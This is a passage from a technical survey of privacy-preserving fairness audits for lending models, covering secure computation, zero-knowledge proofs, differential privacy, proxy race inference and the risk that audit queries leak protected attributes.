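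A malicious client could learn individual decisions even from the counts. It could include one applicant in the test set once, a second twice, a third four times, and so on, up to 1,024 times for the eleventh. The number of approvals would then reveal the decisions on all eleven. The protocol therefore has to check the test set for duplicates or release only the verdict, and the owner should limit how many tests a client can run.

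Hiding the predictions during the test also helps only if the client won't see many predictions afterwards. In Segal and colleagues' system, a client that uses a certified model still learns the decision on each application it submits. A broker that sends the lender 10,000 applications a year will therefore see more decisions than many tests require.

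## Protecting the people in the test data

A fairness test can also expose the people whose records the client uses, because the records contain each person's group and often an outcome such as an unpaid loan, an illness or a conviction. The client may have promised to keep these facts secret, or the law may forbid sharing them. Encrypting the queries, as Xu and colleagues do, hides the records from the model owner, but only helps a client that already has the records.

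Often neither side knows which groups people belong to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives three common reasons: the institution never collected the data, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey (Osoba, He and colleagues, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, 2026). People have good reason to withhold their race, since a company could use it against them.

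### Checking a model with encrypted attributes

*Blind Justice*, the 2018 proposal by Kilbertus and colleagues, lets people contribute their group to a test without telling anyone what it is. It sets three privacy constraints:

- Nobody except the person concerned ever sees the sensitive attribute in readable form.
- Only the owner sees the model.
- Only the regulator sees the rest of the test data, such as incomes and outcomes.

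The protocol works like this:

1. Each person sends the non-sensitive data to the regulator.
2. The person encodes the sensitive attribute as a number z, picks a random number r from 2⁶⁴ possible values, and sends r to the regulator and z − r to the owner (wrapping around at 2⁶⁴). Each share on its own looks like a random number.
3. The owner and the regulator run a joint computation that combines the shares and checks the fairness condition. Both learn whether the model passed, but neither sees the combined values.
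4. If the model passes, the computation also gives the regulator a hash of it, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the weights. A person who later receives a decision can ask the regulator to check that it matches the certified model.

Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on five datasets of 512 to 65,536 people. On a laptop, certification took 0.25 to 0.83 seconds, not counting preparatory computations. Training a fair model under encryption took between one minute and nearly two hours. Hiding the non-sensitive data from the regulator as well would roughly double the computation.

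The protection fails if the owner and the regulator collude, because they can add their shares together and read everyone's attribute. The proof also assumes that both follow the protocol.

The fairness condition also has a weakness. To keep the computation simple, it limits the covariance between people's group and the model's score instead of comparing approval rates. If a linear model approves everyone with a positive score, dividing all its weights by ten also divides the covariance by ten but doesn't change any decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues noticed that one of their training methods met the condition just by shrinking the weights.

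### How the result reveals people's groups

Encryption protects the inputs, but the test result can reveal people's protected attributes. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) consider a company whose developers have everyone's records except the protected attribute. A compliance team has the attribute and tells the developers the demographic parity gap of any model they submit. An outside auditor who reports gaps to a model owner creates the same risk.

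Suppose the test set contains 60 older and 40 young applicants, and the developers want to know which group one applicant belongs to. They submit two models that differ only in that the second also approves this applicant. The second model's approval rate is higher by 1/60 for the older group if the applicant is older, or by 1/40 for the young group if the applicant is young. The change in the gap between the groups' approval rates reveals the applicant's group, even though the two models are almost equally accurate.

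Repeating this for every applicant takes about as many queries as there are people. When one group is small, the developers need far fewer. They can add small random changes to the model's scores, ask for the gap each time, and search for the smallest set of minority members that explains all the answers. This technique, called compressed sensing, needs a number of queries on the order of

N₀ × log(n/N₀)

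where n is the number of people in the test set and N₀ the size of the smaller group.

In an experiment on the Adult Income dataset, about a tenth of the people were Black and the rest white. With 100 people in the test set, 40 queries revealed everyone's race. The 40 models had an average accuracy of 86%, so they would not have looked suspicious. With 1,000 people, 400 queries were enough to reveal everyone's race.

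Reporting only the size of the gap, without saying which group is ahead, doesn't prevent the attack. The developers can still divide people into two groups, and usually know which group is smaller. Even reporting only pass or fail can leak information if the gap is so close to the threshold that changing one decision turns a pass into a failure.

The attack requires knowing how each model treats each person in the test set, so it is much harder if the owner never sees the records. But an owner that suspects a particular person is in the set can build a model that treats that person's profile differently. The simplest protection is to limit how many versions of a model the owner can submit for testing on the same people.

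### What noisy answers cost

The compliance team can also add random noise to each gap it reports. To satisfy differential privacy, the noise has to hide the effect of changing any one person's group. The standard Laplace mechanism adds enough noise for the worst case, a group with only two members, where one person can change the gap by about 0.5. Hamman and colleagues propose a method called Attribute-Conceal, which accounts for the actual group sizes.

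The difference is large for a single answer computed from 3,506 people per group. At ε_DP = 1, the Laplace mechanism produces an error of more than 0.35 half the time, which makes the answer useless. The formula for Attribute-Conceal gives errors above 0.0034 half the time. However, its noise is occasionally extreme, and one answer in twenty is off by more than 0.043, which is nearly as large as a tolerance of 0.05.

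Each additional answer increases the noise, because all the answers share one privacy limit. For 40 queries about 100 people at ε_DP = 10, Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.237 for the Laplace mechanism. Attempts to recover people's race then did no better than guessing.

But an error of 0.012 doesn't fit the paper's formula. With ten people in the smaller group, the formula typically gives noise of about 9, while the gap being measured can't exceed 1. Either the experiment measured error in some other way or it added less noise than the guarantee requires, so 0.012 is not a reliable estimate of how much error privacy protection adds over many queries.

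### The sample cost of noisy group reports

People who trust neither the client nor the owner can add the noise themselves. In randomized response, a survey method from 1965, each person reports their true group with probability 1 − p and the other group with probability p. Nobody can be sure of any one person's group, but the client can still estimate the difference between groups. This is called local differential privacy because each person adds the noise before sharing their data.

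With two groups, a true member is (1 − p)/p times as likely to report a group as a non-member is. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε_DP, so

p = 1 / (1 + e^ε_DP)

At ε_DP = 1, p is 0.269, so more than a quarter of people report the wrong group.

Suppose the two groups are of equal size and have true approval rates r₀ and r₁. Among people who report the first group, a share 1 − p really belong to it and a share p belong to the other. The approval rates by reported group are therefore

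(1 − p)r₀ + p r₁ and p r₀ + (1 − p)r₁

and the difference between them is

(1 − 2p)(r₀ − r₁)

At ε_DP = 1, the factor 1 − 2p is 0.462, so a true gap of 0.10 looks like 0.046.

As with an owner that reverses decisions at random, correcting for this shrinkage requires about

1 / (1 − 2p)²

times as many people, or 4.7 times as many at ε_DP = 1.

The table applies this to a lender that approves 30% of each group. Without noise, the test needs about 1,800 people per group for a 90% chance of certification at ε = δ = 0.05, according to the normal approximation.

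| ε_DP | People who report the wrong group | Increase in sample | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.05 times | 1,900 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 times | 3,100 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 times | 8,400 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 17 times | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 times | 721,000 |

The required sample grows without limit as p approaches one half, where the reports become useless for measuring a gap. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that misreporting with probability one half gives perfect privacy (ε_DP = 0) but severely reduces the data's usefulness.

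The calculation assumes that p is known, that people follow the instructions, and that whether someone misreports does not depend on the model's decision. It also assumes that the groups have similar approval rates, so that mixing them hardly changes the variance.

Noise increases the required sample much more when the groups are unequal in size. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and ε_DP is 1, only 23% of the people who report belonging to the minority actually belong to it. The sample must then be about 11 times as large as a random sample would need to be without noise. The client can't reduce the sample size by seeking out members of the minority, because it doesn't know who they are.

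### Noise on totals instead of individual reports

Protecting privacy hardly weakens the test if a trusted party can see the true groups and add noise only to the totals. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in which the auditor received only a noisy table of right and wrong predictions for each group. They used data on about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia and 222,000 people in New York who might have public health insurance.

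With more than 5,000 people, the results were reliable even at ε_DP = 0.05, but with 1,000 people, the auditor needed an ε_DP of about 0.5. At ε_DP = 0.05, randomized response would require a sample about 1,600 times as large because it adds noise to every report, whereas adding noise to a total typically changes a count of 1,000 approvals by only about 20.

Small samples were a problem even without noise. For a model with a true gap of −0.07, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people gave a gap in the opposite direction. Zaccour and colleagues mention that in 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to investigate an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The results later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

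### Letting the owner release protected data

In Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues' *P2NIA* (2025), the model's owner supplies the test data. The auditor names the protected group and the number of records it wants. The owner runs its model on its own customers' records, then either adds noise to every column or trains a generator that produces artificial records with similar statistics. The auditor calculates the gap from the released data, correcting for the noise if its size is known.

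The main advantage is that the records come from the owner's real population. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained an income model on Californians and estimated its gap between men and women using people from other states. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were off by 0.13 on average. Noise that the auditor can correct may do less harm to the estimate than records from the wrong population.

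The main comparisons use ε_DP = 10, at which noise flips a yes-or-no value in about one of every 22,000 records. The estimates were worse with much stronger privacy. Each additional noisy column also multiplies the number of people the test needs. If both the group and the decision have noise at ε_DP = 1, the noise in each column shrinks the measured gap, and a test of demographic parity needs more than 20 times as many people as it would without noise.

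The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the formula applies ε_DP to each column separately, and privacy losses add up across columns. For a record with 14 columns, an ε_DP of 10 per column gives a total of 140.

The scheme requires an honest owner, since the owner both chooses the records and adds the noise.

### Inferring groups from names and addresses

An auditor can also estimate people's race from their surname and address, as the lending platform audited by Coots and colleagues did. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial composition of people who share a surname with census data on where each group lives. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is often false because relatives live near each other.

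US regulators have used such estimates in car-loan cases since 2013. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is public. Of the people this version labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black. It labeled nearly a third of all Black voters white.

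These errors depend on where people live, so they can widen the measured gap, whereas random errors would shrink it, as randomized response does. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance price for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Mixing up the groups at random would have reduced this difference to $1.71, but the inferred labels raised it to $3.42. This is probably because the method tends to label white people in Black neighborhoods as Black and Black people in white neighborhoods as white, which exaggerates any difference between neighborhoods.

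The errors had the opposite effect for Asian voters, reducing their difference from white voters from $2.04 to $1.77. An auditor therefore can't assume that inferring people's groups always understates or always overstates unfairness.

Using probabilities instead of labels doesn't solve the problem. A person with an 80% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.8 of a member. Suppose half the applicants have an 80% chance of being in group A and the other half a 20% chance, and approval depends only on the true group. The weighted gap in approval rates is then 36% of the true gap, whereas assigning everyone to their more likely group would give 60%. A true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.036 and could pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

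LinkedIn uses weighted averages of this kind to test its ranking systems. One team has the race probabilities and another has the results of the system under test. They match their records using encrypted member numbers, and the first team calculates weighted sums of the results without decrypting them. The second team can decrypt only the group averages. Before the calculation, LinkedIn randomly changes 5.26% of the self-reported races, which corresponds to ε_DP = 4.5 with six categories.

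Osoba and colleagues found no significant disparity in either of the two systems they report on. But they treat overlapping confidence intervals as a sign of low bias. This presumes fairness, and a finding of low bias is even more likely when inference has shrunk the gap. In one test, every group's average was below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because the test had to leave out people abroad and in some US states.

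A more cautious approach is to calculate every gap consistent with the available data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this by combining a company's internal data with separate public data. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants in a postcode where half the applicants are young. Without knowing who is young, the auditor can say only that the approval rate for young applicants is between 0% and 80%. If 95% of the applicants are young, the range narrows to between 37% and 42%. The method can therefore certify a model only if the available data predict people's groups well.

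Sometimes a different attribute is more useful than race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of toxic language detection, where dialect may matter most, although a legal audit could still require the protected attribute.

Randomized response has a clear advantage over inference because the client knows the error rate and can correct for it. With inferred groups, the client has to estimate the errors from people who have stated their group, and those people may not be typical. LinkedIn tried to correct for this in its survey of 6% of members. The corrected estimates got the direction of the bias right but not its size, and LinkedIn abandoned the method.

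## Testing a hidden model with secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs

A verdict reveals almost nothing about a model, but someone has to run the model on the test records. If the owner does this privately, it can make up the results, and the client can't do it without the weights. Cryptography offers two solutions. With secure computation, the two sides run the model together without seeing each other's inputs. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner runs the model alone and then convinces the client that it did so correctly.

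Kilbertus and colleagues used secure computation for linear models and assumed that both sides follow the protocol. Later systems can test neural networks and catch an owner that cheats.

### A regulator signs a hash of the model

In the protocol of Segal and colleagues, a regulator tests the model once, and every client can later check that its own prediction came from the same model:

1. The regulator creates a secret key for signing and a public key with which anyone can check its signatures.
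2. The regulator tells the owner how many records it will test. They start a secure computation, to which the owner supplies the weights and the regulator supplies the records, with each person's group and true outcome.
3. The computation runs the model on every record, counts the errors in each group and applies the sample-size rule. It also computes a hash of the weights.
4. The regulator receives the hash and a single bit, which shows whether the model passed. The owner receives nothing.
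5. If the model passed, the regulator signs the hash together with ε, δ and the name of the fairness measure, and sends the signature to the owner.
6. When a client wants a prediction, it runs another secure computation with the owner. The client supplies an application and receives the prediction, along with the hash of the weights that produced it. It accepts the prediction only if the regulator's signature matches this hash.

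To compute the hash, the parties split the weights into blocks, hash each block, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing a single weight changes the final hash, so an owner that wants to use an uncertified model has to find a second model with the same hash or forge the signature. A secure hash function and signature scheme make both infeasible.

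The fairness check is simple, and nearly all the computation goes into the predictions. With two groups of 5,478 people and ε = δ = 0.05, the rule certifies the model if the groups' error counts differ by at most 54.

The owner never sees the records, but it learns how many there are and which group each belongs to, because the layout of the computation shows which results are added together. The signed text prevents some misuse, such as presenting a certificate for demographic parity at 0.1 as one for equalized odds at 0.05. But it doesn't name the groups, the population or the date. A regulator should probably add these.

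Some regulators have only public test data, which the owner may already know. For them, Segal and colleagues suggest altering each record at random in ways that preserve the person's group and true outcome. This works only if unfair models are also unfair on altered records, an assumption the researchers support with experiments. On altered data from UTKFace, Colored-MNIST and CelebA, models trained on skewed samples had gaps in overall error of 0.139, 0.340 and 0.033, compared with 0.027, 0.007 and 0.010 for ordinary models. The method suits photographs better than loan applications, because cropping a picture doesn't change who is in it, whereas changing an applicant's income may change whether that person would repay.

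### What the hash adds to the cost

Segal and colleagues estimate that checking the hash adds about 25% to the work of making a private prediction. They count AND gates, the elementary operations that account for most of the work in this kind of secure computation. The hash function SHA-3 takes 38,400 of them for 1,600 bits of input, or 24 per bit, and the tree doubles this to 48. To make a prediction, a neural network multiplies each weight by a number and adds up the results. With 32-bit numbers, the multiplication takes 185 gates per bit of the weights and the addition takes 6, for a total of 191, to which the hash adds 48.

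The estimate leaves out activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. It also counts each weight once, although image networks apply the same weight at many places in a picture. Both simplifications overstate the hash's share of the computation, but faster methods for private prediction would increase that share.

The 25% applies to every prediction for a client, but during certification the parties hash the model only once. For a model with a million weights, 3,600 predictions take about 22 trillion AND gates, and the hash takes 1.5 billion.

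A bigger problem is that the owner has to use secure computation for every prediction it makes for a client. Most lenders receive applications and return decisions without it. They could keep doing so if they proved that each decision came from the certified model, but Segal and colleagues thought such proofs would take too much computation to be practical.

### The client runs the test itself

In VerifyML, the system built by Xu and colleagues, the client takes the regulator's place and tests the model on its own records.

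A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply numbers by weights and add up the products, and nonlinear layers. The most common nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The owner and the client split every number in the calculation into two random-looking shares, as the protocol of Kilbertus and colleagues does with the sensitive attributes.

To add two shared numbers, each party just adds its own shares. Multiplication requires some preparation. The parties first create shares of two random numbers x and y and of their product z. To multiply a weight w by an input v, they reveal w − x and v − y, which look random, and then use

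wv = (w − x)(v − y) + x(v − y) + (w − x)y + z

For example, if w = 6, v = 5, x = 2 and y = 9, then z = 18 and the right-hand side is −16 − 8 + 36 + 18, or 30. No term multiplies two secret numbers, so each party can work out its share of the result alone.

The parties can use each triple only once. They make the triples in advance with homomorphic encryption, which lets a party add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Xu and colleagues create one triple for a whole matrix instead of one for each multiplication. For matrix-vector products, this cuts the data exchanged at this stage by a factor of 8 to 13 compared with Overdrive, an earlier general-purpose system.

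To compute ReLU, the parties use a garbled circuit to check whether a shared number is negative. The client builds a small circuit for this check and replaces the 0 and 1 on each wire with two random labels. It sends the owner the scrambled circuit and the labels for the client's share. The owner gets the labels for its own share through oblivious transfer, which lets it receive only those labels without revealing its share to the client. The owner can then run the circuit without knowing what any label means.

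Authentication codes let the client detect an owner that changes numbers during the computation. The client picks a secret number α, and for every shared value v the parties also hold shares of αv. If the owner raises its share of v by 2, it must raise its share of αv by 2α to avoid detection, but it doesn't know α. At the end, the client checks all the values together and discards the predictions if anything doesn't match. The chance of missing a manipulation is about one in a trillion. This check doesn't catch an owner that supplies a fairer model than the one it actually uses from the start.

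Xu and colleagues timed VerifyML on two neural networks for images, LeNet (about 60,000 weights) and ResNet-18 (about 11 million). The table shows the resources needed for one prediction when both computers are on the same local network.

| Model | Preparation | Time once the input is known | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 93 seconds | 1.0 second | 264 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 31.7 hours | 5.5 seconds | 258 GB |

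A fairness test needs thousands of predictions. If the time and data for each prediction add up, 3,600 predictions take about four days and 950 GB for LeNet, and 13 years and 930,000 GB for ResNet-18. The parties can prepare before the client has any records and can use many machines at once, but they still have to exchange all the data. VerifyML is therefore practical for testing small networks, but hardly for one the size of ResNet-18.

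VerifyML also leaves the model open to copying, because the client receives every prediction. The parties could prevent this by revealing only the total number of approvals in each group. They could count the approvals with another garbled circuit at the end of the calculation, while they still hold the predictions in shares. This would probably add little overhead.

The owner also has to trust the client to follow the protocol, since the client builds the garbled circuits and could build ones that compute something else. Two other systems, MUSE and SIMC, protect against a dishonest client but assume an honest owner.

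### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The owner can also run the whole test itself and prove the result. It first publishes a commitment, which binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. The commitment can be a hash of the weights combined with a long random number.

The random number matters for simple models. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard that gives 0 to 20 points for each of five features. There are about four million such scorecards, so a competitor who saw a plain hash of the lender's scorecard could hash them all within seconds and find the match. Including the random number in the hash prevents this. The protocol of Segal and colleagues uses a plain hash and relies on the weights being too hard to guess, which is reasonable for a large neural network but not for a scorecard.

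The owner then gives a zero-knowledge proof of a statement about the committed model, for instance that it approves 31% of one group in a test set and 30% of another. An honest owner can always convince the client of a true statement, and a cheating owner has only a negligible chance of convincing the client of a false one. The client learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

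The client can check the proof without repeating the calculation. In many systems, the owner expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials and commits to the numbers in them. The client then checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if an equation is false, checking it at a random point from about 2¹²⁸ possibilities will almost certainly reveal the error. The owner can usually use a hash function to pick the points, so that everyone can check the same proof.

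The most direct way to prove group fairness is to prove every prediction on a test set and then the rates in each group. *FairZK* uses this method as a baseline for its own. The computing resources required are no longer prohibitive for a network with about 21,000 weights. On the Adult Income data, a laptop proved the predictions of a network this size for all 45,222 people in 40 seconds, and the client checked the 614 MB proof in 1.4 seconds.

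Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow for very large models. *FairZK* cites a system called zkLLM, which uses graphics processors and takes 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 3,600 runs would take more than five weeks.

With this method, the owner must see the test records to run the model on them. The proof also covers only those records. The sample-size rule can extend the result to the population they came from, but only if the records are a random sample and the owner committed to the model before seeing them.

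### Certificates for a single decision

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model's owner attaches a certificate of individual fairness to each decision. The certificate gives a radius around the applicant. Anyone whose unprotected features lie within that radius should get the same decision, regardless of protected attributes such as gender. For example, a radius of 0.3 covers people whose income, debts and other unprotected features, taken together, differ from the applicant's by no more than 0.3 standard deviations.

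A ReLU network divides all possible applications into regions and behaves like a linear model within each one. To find the radius, the owner starts in the applicant's region and crosses the borders between regions in order of distance, until reaching a border where the decision changes. The owner repeats this for every value of the protected attribute and reports the smallest distance. To reduce the computation needed for the proof, the owner uses a simpler formula that may underestimate the radius but never overestimates it.

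The published algorithm measures the distance to a change of decision once with gender set to "woman" and once with it set to "man", but it seems to omit a necessary check that the two decisions match at the starting point. If a model approves every man and refuses every woman, the decision never changes within either gender, so nothing limits the radius. The owner could fix this by also proving that the applicant would get the same decision with any other value of the attribute.

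Even with this check, the certificates don't limit the gap between groups. If a lender looks only at income, an applicant's age never affects the decision, and the radius depends only on how far the applicant's income is from the threshold. But if young people earn less, the lender still approves a smaller share of them.

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of two to eight neurons each. Generating the proof for one decision took between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes on average, not counting earlier preparation, and checking it took seconds. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method doesn't scale to large networks. The proof also reveals how many borders the search crossed.

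*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presented a much more scalable system called PANDA. It proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input don't change the prediction, although the paper describes it as a way to prove fairness too. PANDA draws one straight line above each activation function and one below it, and carries these limits through the network to bound the output. This took less than six minutes for networks with 2.9 million weights. If the limits are too loose, the proof fails even if the claim is true, so a failed proof leaves the question undecided.

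PANDA's only fairness benchmark is one run on one of FairProof's small networks for the Adult Income data. It took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof. Zhong and colleagues don't measure a gap between groups. An owner could probably use PANDA for individual fairness by running it for each value of the protected attribute and comparing the decisions. But the code they tested uses versions of the proofs that don't hide the weights. They expect versions that hide them to be slower by a small constant factor.

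### A bound calculated from the weights

The system in *FairZK* needs no test records. The model's owner proves an upper limit on the fairness gap, calculated from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population. For each feature i, these statistics are the difference dᵢ between the two groups' averages and the largest distance bᵢ between anyone's value and their group's average. They can come from a census or from a private dataset, whose holder then proves that it calculated them correctly.

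For a logistic regression with weights wᵢ, the gap between the two groups' average scores is at most

¼ × |Σ wᵢdᵢ| + ½ × Σ |wᵢ|bᵢ

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability. The first term reflects the difference between the groups' averages, and the second accounts for the spread of people around those averages.

The second term makes the bound very loose. Suppose a lender uses only income, in units of $10,000, with a weight of 0.5. The groups' average incomes differ by $10,000, and one applicant earns $100,000 more than their group's average. The bound is then 0.125 + 2.5, or 2.625, although two average scores can't differ by more than 1. The derivation would also work with people's average distance from their group's average instead of the largest distance. If the average distance were $20,000 in both groups, the bound would be 0.625,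 still far too high to be useful.

For neural networks, the calculation goes layer by layer, and the bound gets looser at each one. At each layer, the calculation multiplies the bound by the weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Calculating this norm inside a proof would be slow, so the owner calculates it outside and proves only that the answer is right. For large matrices, this is up to about a thousand times faster.

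The next table shows some of the 18 models in the experiments. German is a dataset of 1,000 credit decisions. COMPAS contains records of 5,278 defendants and is used to predict whether they will reoffend.

| Dataset | Model | Demographic parity gap | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Adult | logistic regression, trained for fairness | 0.048 | 1.17 |
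| Adult | neural network, partly trained for fairness | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Adult | neural network, trained for fairness | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| German | neural network, trained for fairness | 0.014 | 301.22 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.249 | 172.99 |

All 18 bounds are greater than 1, so none can show that a model meets any tolerance. *FairZK* acknowledges this and suggests using the bound as a relative score for models of the same design. In the experiments, models with smaller gaps had lower scores within each dataset and type of model. But the two neural networks for Adult have almost the same score, although one has a gap 14 times as large as the other. The score can also rank models from different datasets in the wrong order, as the German network is much fairer than the COMPAS network but has a worse score.

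An owner can also improve its result just by shrinking the weights, as with the covariance condition of Kilbertus and colleagues. Dividing all the weights of the first model in the table by 300 lowers the bound from 10.32 to 0.034, below a tolerance of 0.05, but leaves the gap in approval rates at 0.192. The proof is valid because all the scores are now close to 50% and the groups' average scores hardly differ, but it doesn't limit the gap in approval rates.

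The main advantage of this method is speed. A laptop took 343 seconds to prove the bound for a network with 47 million weights. The proof was 1,175 MB, and checking it took 16 seconds. For a network of similar size, Franzese and colleagues estimated that proving every prediction on a large test set would take 17 years, although with a slower proof system. For the smaller Adult network, *FairZK* needed half a second, compared with 40 seconds for proving every prediction. But proving every prediction gives the actual gap in the data, so a client should prefer it whenever the model is small enough.

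### Secure hardware

If the client and the owner both trust a chip manufacturer, they can run the test with much less computation. Some processors made by Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data inside. The owner sends its encrypted weights to the program, and the client sends its encrypted test records. The program runs the model, calculates the gap, and releases only the verdict and a commitment to the weights.

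The processor also signs a hash of the program with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation, and it lets both sides check that the machine is running the agreed program before they send anything. Because the program works on ordinary numbers inside the protected area, it runs at close to normal speed. Several thousand predictions from a network like ResNet-18 would take minutes, instead of the years VerifyML would need.

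One disadvantage is that security depends on the manufacturer's design and keys. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. With such a key, an owner could sign a false verdict. An owner that runs the test on its own server also has physical access to the processor, which makes further attacks possible. A machine run by someone other than the owner is therefore a better choice for the client.

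### Who learns what

The table compares the methods. "Tester" means the client or the regulator.

| Method | What the tester learns | What the owner learns about the records | What the result covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator certifies (Segal and colleagues) | verdict and hash | their number and groups | a population | estimated 25% more than private prediction |
| Client tests, VerifyML (Xu and colleagues) | every prediction | their number | the test set, or a population if the client applies the sample-size rule | 94 seconds (LeNet) or 31.7 hours (ResNet-18) per prediction |
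| Owner proves every prediction | rates in each group | everything needed to run the model | the test set, or a population under the conditions above | 40 seconds for 45,222 predictions with 21,000 weights |
| Owner proves a radius, FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) | decision, radius and number of borders crossed | the applicant's data | one query | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes for tiny networks |
| Owner proves a bound (*FairZK*) | a fairness score | no records needed | average scores in any population with the given statistics | 343 seconds for 47 million weights |
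| Secure hardware | verdict and commitment | nothing, if the hardware is secure | a population, under the same conditions as for a regulator | close to ordinary computation |

The cryptographic systems hide the weights but generally reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and neurons. Ito and colleagues' method for extracting weights requires this information. An owner can add dummy neurons and layers to conceal the true size, but this increases the amount of computation.

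If a lender's model has a few tens of thousands of weights and the broker is willing to show the lender the test records, proving every prediction is probably the best choice. If the broker isn't willing, the two can use secure computation, which may take days but reveals only the verdict. For a network with many millions of weights, secure hardware is the only one of these options that can test approval rates in a reasonable time.

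## Whether the result holds for the model in use

Cryptography can show that one committed model met a fairness condition on one set of people. The broker wants to know how the lender's model will treat next month's applicants, which takes three further assumptions:

1. The test data are independent of the model. This fails if the owner knows the test records before it fixes the model.
2. The answers in the test come from the model that customers get. This fails if the owner can recognize the auditor's queries and answers them differently.
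3. Neither the model nor the population changes afterwards. This fails when the owner retrains the model or when different people start to apply.

Retraining and new kinds of applicants are part of normal business, so even a test of an honest lender needs safeguards.

### Fixing the model before drawing the data

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published systems for certifying models and found that six don't reliably keep the test data independent of the model. Some don't specify when the owner learns the test data, and others trust the owner to supply honest data. In their experiments, models could have a fairness gap close to zero on records the owner knew beforehand but close to 1 on other people from the same population. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reveal the problem.

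Their remedy is to carry out the test in a fixed order, which they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The owner sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population and sends it to the owner.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the fairness condition on this sample.

The sample doesn't exist until the model is fixed, so the model can't depend on it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies even if the owner is dishonest.

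For demographic parity, the auditor picks a target gap t and a sampling error d for each group's approval rate. The model passes if its empirical gap is at most t + 2d. Two guarantees follow:

- A model with a true gap of at most t passes.
- A model with a true gap above t + 4d fails, so a pass supports the claim that the gap is at most t + 4d.

Each guarantee fails with probability at most 4 exp(−2md²), where m is the number of people in the smaller group.

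The client's tolerance ε corresponds to t + 4d, so setting t to ε weakens the test considerably. With 14,023 people per group and an error probability of 5%, d is 0.0125, and a client that sets t to 0.05 learns only that the gap is at most 0.10. To certify a gap of at most 0.05 with this sample, the client has to set t to zero. If it also wants every model with a gap of up to 0.02 to pass, it needs about 39,000 people per group.

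When ε is t + 4d, the passing condition is the same as in Claim 1 without the label factor. Luck and colleagues therefore keep the statistics of Segal and colleagues almost unchanged, but add a guarantee for honest owners and a formal proof that the order of the steps protects the client.

The owner sees the sample, so the auditor can use it only once. The auditor needs new people to test a new version of the model or to repeat the test after a failure. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts and divide δ by that limit, as with repeated looks at the data. Otherwise, an unfair model could have up to a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts at δ = 0.05.

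One system in the survey used this order to test accuracy and added a financial incentive. The client commits to its test data, and both sides put money in escrow. The client then reveals the data, and the owner loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. A fairness test could use the same arrangement.

### Test data that neither side controls

Commit-sample-prove protects the client from the owner, but the owner still has to trust the auditor to draw the sample honestly. *AudiFair*, by Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), uses joint coin tossing so that neither side can manipulate the test data.

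In a typical protocol of this kind, the owner picks a random number and sends the auditor a commitment to it. The auditor then picks and reveals its own number, and the owner opens its commitment. The two numbers together form the seed for the test data, and the seed is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The owner learns the seed first and could refuse to open its commitment, so the auditor has to count a refusal as a failed test. The lottery number described earlier serves the same purpose and is more convincing to outsiders, who may suspect that the owner and auditor agreed on their numbers.

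Masserova and colleagues tested their system on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many small trees. For an XGBoost model with 100 trees and a dataset of 10,000 samples with 10 features, the owner took 42 seconds to create the proof and the auditor 2 seconds to check it.

A sample with 5,000 people from each group is large enough to be useful. With that sample, the model can be certified at ε = δ = 0.05 under Claim 1 if the empirical gap is at most 0.008. The sharper bound on the difference between two groups allows a gap of up to 0.025.

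The whole certification takes place before the model goes into use and needs no data from real customers, so an unfair model can fail before it is used to refuse anyone. But even with a fair coin toss, the source of the test data may not resemble the lender's applicants. If the records come from a fixed collection that the owner already knows, the result holds only for that collection.

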